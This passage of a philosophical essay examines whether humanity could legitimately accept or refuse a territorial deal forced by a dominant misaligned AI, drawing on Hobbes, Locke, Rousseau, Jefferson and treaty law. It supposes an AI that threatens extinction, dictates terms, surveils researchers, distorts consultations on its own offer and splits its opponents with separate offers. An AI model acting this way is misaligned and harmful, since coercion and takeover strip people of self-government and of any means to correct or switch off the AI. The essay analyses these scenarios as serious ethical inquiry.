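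Other philosophers think that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone a say in almost everything. Few decisions would affect more people than how to divide the universe, so on this view no national cabinet could make that decision alone.

The principle might also give the AI a say, since the deal would affect it. If each of its copies had a vote, the copies running in a few data centers could outvote humanity. Liebman mentions a related worry, that giving votes to billions of artificial beings could skew elections. Humans could answer that the AI is already represented as the other party to the deal, and that nobody should vote on both sides of a negotiation.

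Under a theory based on results, the cabinet has authority if people would do better by following it than by deciding for themselves. Joseph Raz defended a version of this theory in 1986. In this example, people who value all resources equally would do better to fight, while people on the steep curve would do far better to accept the deal. The cabinet would have to choose whose values to follow, and the theory provides no obvious way to do so. If the AI's chance of winning were above 95 percent, both groups would do better under the deal, so the cabinet would not have to choose between them.

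Maritime law has a rule for emergencies that may fit the cabinet's situation better than any of these theories. A ship's master may sell rotting cargo without the owners' permission if he can't reach them in time, has no reasonable alternative and acts honestly in their interest. A cabinet trying to save lives might claim similar authority. But it would have to concede as little as it could, just as a master who could save half the cargo would have no excuse for selling all of it. It would also have to use the 48 hours to consult other governments and ask for more time.

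A government could offer to sign *ad referendum*, which in treaty practice means that the signature counts only if the state later confirms it. An AI whose power was growing might not mind waiting, but by the time people had voted, it might no longer need to offer them 5 percent of future resources.

### Asking citizens before the emergency

Before any AI makes a demand, people could also discuss what they would concede. One way is a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, hear evidence and make recommendations. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a global assembly to decide how fast AI should advance.

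Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who work together can catch a stag that feeds them all for days, but if one doubts the others and chases a hare, the stag escapes. In the same way, companies and governments might prefer to slow down together but keep racing only because they don't trust each other. To build trust, they need ways to verify what their rivals are doing and a witness they all believe. Evaluators working for the AI companies can't reassure a rival government, but an assembly independent of both companies and governments might.

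A global lottery for 1,000 seats would on average choose about 176 people from India, 170 from China, 42 from the United States and 8 from Britain. Such a group would have a much better claim to speak for humanity than a British cabinet, but it would need far longer than 48 hours. In the Global Assembly of 2021, 100 people from around the world deliberated online about climate change for 68 hours over 11 weeks.

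Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a faster method with three stages. First, AI chatbots would question a large part of the world's population and, within months, produce a draft statement of what people want from AI. People would then test the draft in online discussions. National assemblies and referendums would follow over several years, ending in a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN.

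Anthropic has used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in a week. At that rate, a cabinet could hear from about 23,000 people in 48 hours. That is enough for a large poll, but Anthropic's users aren't a random sample of humanity, and the people answering would have no time to discuss the offer with each other. The interviewer would also be an AI, and Landemore acknowledges that models can distort the views they summarize. A misaligned AI running a consultation on its own offer would have a motive to distort them.

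An assembly could contribute more by meeting years before an emergency. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which takes speed and expertise. They are better at setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and at judging afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. For example, an assembly might let officials concede other stars but not self-government on Earth. It might also forbid them to sign anything permanent unless independent experts put the AI's chance of winning above 95 percent.

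If the assembly published such limits and the AI learned that officials could accept as little as 5 percent, it would have little reason to offer more. The assembly could instead publish what kinds of things officials may give up and keep the percentages secret, though hiding them from a dominant AI might be impossible.

Officials might also ignore the limits. Landemore compares the proposed global statement to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by violating. Ministers who expected everyone to die would probably not worry much about their reputations. But if they wanted to act on the public's behalf, they would at least know what people had said when not under threat.

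### People who don't exist yet

Most people bound by a permanent settlement would be born after it was signed. If the population stays at its present size and people live for 80 years, about 100 trillion people will be born in the next million years. People alive today would be about one in 12,500 of those affected.

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison about the rights of future generations on September 6, 1789. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something without using it up, as a tenant might pick an orchard's fruit but not cut down the trees. From mortality tables, Jefferson calculated that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years. He concluded that no law, constitution or public debt could rightfully last longer than that.

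Jefferson imagined that two earlier French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equaled everything France's land produced. He denied that the living French would have to hand their country over to the Genoese. A settlement with an AI would resemble that loan, because people alive today would get safety and their descendants would lose the stars. Under Jefferson's rule, the settlement would expire after 19 years, and an AI that wanted the resources for billions of years would never accept that.

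Thomas Paine made a similar objection in *Rights of Man* (1791). Edmund Burke had defended a declaration in which the English Parliament submitted itself and future generations to the crown forever. Paine called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies.

The usual reply is that every lasting decision binds people who come later. Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867, and no Russian born since has had a say in it. People also affect later generations when they burn coal, drain a marsh or have no children. Madison answered Jefferson in February 1790 that some debts, such as money borrowed to fight off a conquest, chiefly benefit posterity. Refusing the AI's offer would also decide for future people, since it would carry a 90 percent risk that none of them would be born.

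Paine could accept part of this reply. He thought old laws remained valid because the living could repeal them and consented to them by not doing so. On that view, whether later generations can undo a decision matters more than how long it lasts. Russia and the United States could still agree to reverse the sale of Alaska, but humans could not repeal a treaty that a dominant AI enforced. Terms that gave each generation a real chance to renegotiate would largely answer Paine's objection.

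Somebody might also consent on future people's behalf. Under England's Variation of Trusts Act 1958, a judge can approve changes to a family trust on behalf of unborn grandchildren, but only if the changes benefit them. That test would be hard to apply to a treaty with an AI. Whether humans fought or signed the treaty would affect who met whom and when they had children, so almost nobody born long after the treaty would have existed if humans had fought and won. If their lives were worth living, they could not claim that the treaty had made them worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

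Some philosophers think people can wrong descendants who would not otherwise have existed. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only because a slaveholder pays them $50,000 for it. The child's life is worth living, and without the sale the child would never have existed, but the couple still seem to have done something terrible. A treaty that left people 200 million galaxies and their own governments would not be much like this sale. Putting them permanently under an AI's rule would be more like it, though the people who signed such a treaty would be doing it to save lives, not for money.

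Jefferson later made a lasting decision without being sure he had the authority. In 1803 his envoys agreed to buy Louisiana from Napoleon, under a treaty that the United States had six months to ratify. Neither side asked the Native nations who lived on most of the land. Jefferson believed the purchase went beyond the Constitution and drafted an amendment to permit it, but dropped the idea after hearing that Napoleon might change his mind. He compared himself to a guardian who invests a child's money and later tells the grown child, "you may disavow me". People born under a treaty with a dominant AI could disavow whoever had signed it, but would still have to live by its terms.

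## Whether a deal made under threat binds, and whether refusal is defensible

Suppose a government had the authority to sign for everyone, and accepted an AI's terms because the AI would otherwise probably have killed them all. If the government's engineers found a way to disable the AI thirty years later, it would have to decide whether it still owed the AI anything. The AI would have considered this possibility before making the offer.

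### Promises made out of fear

In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that fear doesn't cancel a promise. He says a prisoner who promises his captor a ransom owes the money, because he gets his life in return, and a weak prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one has to keep it. Hobbes's theory of government all but required this conclusion, because he thought people set up governments out of fear.

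Hobbes does allow exceptions. Nobody can give up the right to resist an attacker who is trying to kill them, so a promise not to resist is void. A prince may also go back to war if something new gives him good reason to be afraid, but not because of a danger he knew about when he signed. Humans who had promised the stars to an AI would therefore have to leave the stars alone, unless they discovered, for example, that the AI was preparing to wipe out humanity. Hobbes also rules out agreements with animals because they can't understand or accept an offer, but an AI could do both.

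Locke disagrees in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). A robber who breaks into a house and forces the owner at knifepoint to sign over his estate has no right to it. An unjust conqueror has no more right than the robber, however many soldiers he commands. He ought to release his victims from their promises, and if he doesn't, they may decide for themselves whether to keep them.

Locke argues that even a conqueror who fought a just war gains only limited rights. If humans attacked a harmless AI and lost, Locke would give the AI power over the lives of those who had joined the attack, and compensation for the damage. But he points out that a war seldom destroys more than a year or two of harvests, while land produces harvests forever, so the damage could hardly ever be worth a country. By the same reasoning, the AI could demand replacements for its destroyed data centers, but not most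 future resources.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau argues that yielding to force is at most prudent, never a duty. A traveler may hand his purse to an armed robber, but he has no obligation to do so if he can safely keep it. Against Hobbes's ransom example, Rousseau argues that a conqueror has no right to kill enemies who have laid down their arms, so he can't fairly demand anything in return for sparing them.

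Locke and Rousseau have the better moral argument. An agent that threatens to kill billions of people unless they give it the universe doesn't earn their obedience by sparing them. Hobbes's argument is stronger as practical advice, because a prisoner whose promises don't bind him can't bargain for his release.

### Why losers' treaties usually stand

For centuries international law was closer to Hobbes's view that promises made under threat can bind. War was a lawful way to settle disputes, so a treaty was valid even if the winner had forced the loser to give up a province. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025) describes how this changed after states renounced war in a 1928 pact. When Japan seized Manchuria three years later, the United States refused to recognize the conquest, and the League of Nations told its members to do the same.

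Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Yet defeated states still sign peace treaties, and the treaties usually stand. Rasmussen examined 55 peace agreements made since 1945 and found that no international body had invalidated any of them under Article 52, and no signatory state had asked for this.

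This is partly because the article covers only unlawful force. A country that starts a war and loses can't use the article to escape the peace terms, just as the Axis powers' allies couldn't escape theirs after 1945. Modern agreements also tend to avoid the question. India and Pakistan, for example, have had a ceasefire line in Kashmir since 1949 without ever agreeing who owns the territory.

Victims may also prefer to keep a bad bargain. In 1981 the United States made a deal with Iran to free American hostages. The Justice Department advised that the deal was probably void because it was coerced, but President Reagan honored it.

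Lawyers disagree about how much coercion it takes to void a treaty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Red lines in a grey zone* explains how this dispute applies to a possible treaty between Russia and Ukraine. On a broad reading, the treaty would be void if Russia's invasion had significantly influenced Ukraine's decision to sign. The post supports a stricter reading, on which Ukraine's consent would count as long as it had a real choice and a meaningful role in setting the terms.

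The strict reading has the odd consequence that the more dominant an AI was, the less a promise made to it would bind humans. Humans with an even chance of winning a war would have a real choice, so they would have to keep a promise to give up half of future resources. But they would owe nothing if they promised 99 percent because they had no chance of winning.

Article 52 wouldn't literally apply to either case, because the Convention governs treaties between states. The article also doesn't mention economic pressure. Just Security notes that only a non-binding declaration attached to the Convention condemns it. An AI that ran the world's power grids and farms might use such pressure to get what it wanted, by threatening to stop working.

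### The cost of being free to break a promise

Humans would have less to offer an AI if they could rightfully break their word. Rasmussen quotes the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, who thought that a state that could not rely on a peace treaty would be safe only after the "total and entire destruction" of its enemy.

By the earlier calculation, an AI that always wants more and has a 90 percent chance of winning a war should accept 95 percent of the future only if it thinks humans are at least about 95 percent likely to keep their promise. If it expected them to follow Locke, it might prefer to fight, or it might insist that they first surrender their weapons, chip factories and AI researchers so that they couldn't break the promise. Locke's principle, which is meant to protect victims of threats, could therefore leave humans defenseless.

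International lawyers face a version of this problem. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids treaties procured by the unlawful threat or use of force. Rasmussen wants states to uphold it even when it makes a particular war harder to end, because aggressors have less reason to attack if nobody will recognize what they gain. A post on the Völkerrechtsblog counters that insisting on free consent prolongs wars and that the law should give more weight to peace. Rasmussen's argument is weaker against a dominant AI, because the AI wouldn't need anyone's recognition and there might never be a second AI to deter.

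The AI would care whether humans *would* break the deal, which depends only partly on whether they have the right to. According to Practice Source's *A Legal Framework for a Russia-Ukraine Peace Agreement*, only the coerced state can object that a treaty was made under coercion, and it may choose not to. Humans who enjoyed a secure peace could make the same choice, particularly if breaking the deal risked another war. An AI might therefore worry less about whether humans think the deal is morally binding than about whether their engineers are learning to disable it.

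Humans could also make the promise more binding by confirming it later. Rasmussen argues that a ceasefire or a troop withdrawal can weaken the link between the original violence and a later agreement. An AI could do something similar by giving humans a reliable off-switch and asking them, after some years, to confirm the treaty. If they did, their consent would mean much more. But the AI would have to accept a real risk that they would refuse, and an AI willing to do that probably wouldn't have needed to threaten them.

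### Whether a people can sell its freedom

Some philosophers think people can't sign away their freedom even if nobody threatens them. Locke argues in his chapter on slavery that people have no right to destroy themselves, so they can't give anyone else absolute power over their lives. He distinguishes slavery from the "drudgery" of servants in ancient Israel, who sold their labor but went free if their master knocked out a tooth.

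John Stuart Mill gives a different reason in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that society normally lets people make their own choices because they are pursuing what they value. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of that liberty, so respect for his liberty can't justify the sale.

Rousseau applies a similar idea to whole peoples. He argues that a people exists because its members agreed to govern themselves together, so it would destroy itself by submitting to another ruler. He also denies that parents can give away their children's liberty, though parents may accept conditions on their children's behalf to keep them safe.

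These arguments count heavily against a deal in which an AI supports everyone in luxury but no human can ever change a law, and much less against one that leaves humans the Earth and their own governments. Under the second deal, people would give up places where nobody has ever lived and would keep making choices about their own lives. Rousseau allows a people to make agreements with outsiders as long as it doesn't give up part of itself. Mill might still dislike a treaty that nobody could ever cancel, because he doubted that any contracts should be completely irrevocable, except perhaps those about money or things worth money.

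People's freedom on Earth would depend on who enforced the treaty. The AI would probably forbid humans to build a rival, and it might want to inspect laboratories and read researchers' messages to enforce the ban. If it alone decided what counted as a violation and how to punish it, humans would govern themselves only for as long as it let them. The law protected Locke's servant by freeing him if his master was violent. Without such protection, people with 200 million galaxies might be less free than they would be with one planet and an AI they could switch off.

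It is more reasonable to conclude that humans may accept even the harsher deal to survive, and may later try to escape it, than that they should choose death. Locke and Mill were writing mainly about people who could refuse slavery and go on living. A person who dies fighting has no future choices either, so Mill's argument gives him little reason to prefer death.

### Fighting with little chance of winning

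Just-war theory, the philosophical tradition on when war is morally permissible, usually requires a reasonable prospect of success, because it is hard to justify killing people for nothing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war treats this requirement as part of a broader comparison. A country with a low chance of winning may still fight if every other option is worse and the good it could achieve is worth the harm. So whether people could justify fighting an AI if they had only a 10 percent chance of winning also depends on what they would get by giving in.

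The same requirement looks much harsher when one person faces certain death. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, quotes Suzanne Uniacke's view that people can't claim self-defense if they believe their force can't hold off the attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a case by Daniel Statman that makes her view hard to accept. Gunmen have surrounded a man called Wayne and are going to kill him. He can shoot one or two of them, but he can't save himself. If force is permissible only when it can help hold off an attack, he has to let them kill him without fighting back.

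Statman rejected that conclusion in 2008. The gunmen threaten Wayne's life, but they also treat him as an object to dispose of. By fighting back, Wayne asserts that he is more than that. His resistance succeeds in defending what Statman calls his honor, even though he dies.

In *Necessity and Liability* (2016), Joseph Bowen objects that honor can't justify much harm. Bowen thinks a woman who could walk away from an attacker in complete safety might be justified in breaking his leg to defend her honor, but not in killing him. Bowen also asks why she has to hurt anyone to express her worth. In *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain* (2011), Øverland suggests that honor depends on the attitude with which people face their attackers, not on firing a few useless shots.

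It is also unclear whether an AI can insult anyone. Philosophers who study self-defense generally don't think that a falling rock violates the rights of the person it lands on. If a misaligned AI is more like the rock, people who refuse its deal may not be resisting any contempt. But it is more like the gunmen if it understands what it is threatening to do and why people object.

But the biggest difference between Wayne and humanity is that Wayne has no offer to accept, so he loses at most a few minutes of life by fighting. People who refused an AI's terms could lose decades of life, along with their children and everyone else they know. Statman's argument is therefore much more convincing if the AI intends to kill everyone whatever people do.

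A closer comparison may be an invasion in which nobody dies unless the victims resist. David Rodin used this case to challenge the idea that countries may defend themselves because their citizens have a right to life. If surrender would save every life, that right can't justify fighting. Yet most people think a country may resist annexation. One explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that citizens' interests in governing themselves can together justify a war that no single person's political interests could. Another is that nobody can be certain an invasion will stay bloodless.

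Both explanations support refusing an AI that wants to rule the Earth, or one that nobody can trust. They give much less support to a war over distant galaxies if the AI would leave human governments alone and keep its word.

### Risking other people's lives

Unlike Wayne, who risks only his own life, people who refuse an AI's offer risk everyone's. Suppose 70 percent of humanity would accept the offer and 30 percent would rather fight. A war with a 90 percent chance of extinction would kill an expected 5.2 billion or so of the people who wanted the deal. Accepting the deal would keep the 2.5 billion who wanted to fight alive, but on terms they hated.

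The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. By that standard, the people who want peace have a very strong complaint against refusing the deal. Refusal would expose them to a 90 percent risk of death so that others could have a 10 percent chance of keeping more of the universe. Those who object to the deal would also lose something important if it went ahead, especially if the AI took away self-government, but most of them would probably survive.

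Even if most people wanted to refuse the deal, refusing would still impose the risk on those who didn't. A patient may choose an operation that she has only a 10 percent chance of surviving, but a majority vote in her ward wouldn't entitle a surgeon to perform it on every patient there. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and most of us would be horrified if parents took that kind of risk with a child's life to protect an inheritance.

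Governments force people to share the risks of war, including people who would rather surrender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that governments need their citizens' authorization to fight, and that fighting without it is a further wrong. But ordinary wars are much less dangerous than a war that could cause extinction. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population, and a war with a 90 percent chance of extinction would be expected to kill 30 times that share.

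Even after a government has signed, a small group that believed the treaty was void could attack the AI's data centers and start the war that everyone else had agreed to avoid. The *Second Treatise of Government* allows conquered people to rebel, but warns that they must be sure their cause is worth the trouble, and that they will answer to God for the harm they do to others.

An AI could avoid part of this problem by making each person a separate offer, so that those who accepted would be safe and the rest could fight. Each adult who refused would then risk only their own life. But if many people accepted, the others would be less likely to win, and the AI would have an effective way to divide its opponents.

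### A secure 5 percent or a 10 percent chance of everything

The British cabinet in the previous section had to choose between a permanent 5 percent of future resources and a war with a 90 percent chance of extinction. Suppose that the AI would also let humans govern themselves, and that everyone is certain it will keep the agreement.

People who value all resources equally have a serious case for refusing, since fighting is worth twice as much to them as the offer. They don't need Statman's argument, because they aren't fighting for honor alone, and a war they will probably lose can still be justified if it is better than the alternatives.

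Humans should still bargain before they fight, since just-war theory treats war as a last resort. If the AI would concede up to 12 percent, as in the earlier example, a deal that gives humans 11 percent would be better for both sides than war.

For people on the steep curve, the original offer is already worth more than 99.99 percent as much as owning everything. By refusing it, they would give up a secure future for a 10 percent chance of a barely better one. If the AI wouldn't raise its offer, the two groups would have to make a single decision. Those who wanted peace would have the stronger claim, because accepting a 90 percent chance of death is a greater sacrifice than giving up galaxies.

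That claim is weaker if the offer is less attractive. If the AI insisted on ruling the Earth, many more people might consider the loss comparable to death, though they still couldn't assume that everyone agreed. If the AI were likely to kill people after they disarmed, accepting would also risk everyone's lives. If it were certain to kill them, humans would be in Wayne's position and could fight without taking a secure future from anyone.

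People who accepted the 5 percent could still defend their honor without violence, as Bowen's objection suggests. They could sign under protest and declare that the AI had no right to what it was taking. The United States did something similar when it refused for half a century to recognize the Soviet Union's annexation of the Baltic states. But the AI might take such a declaration as a warning that humans would break the treaty as soon as they could.
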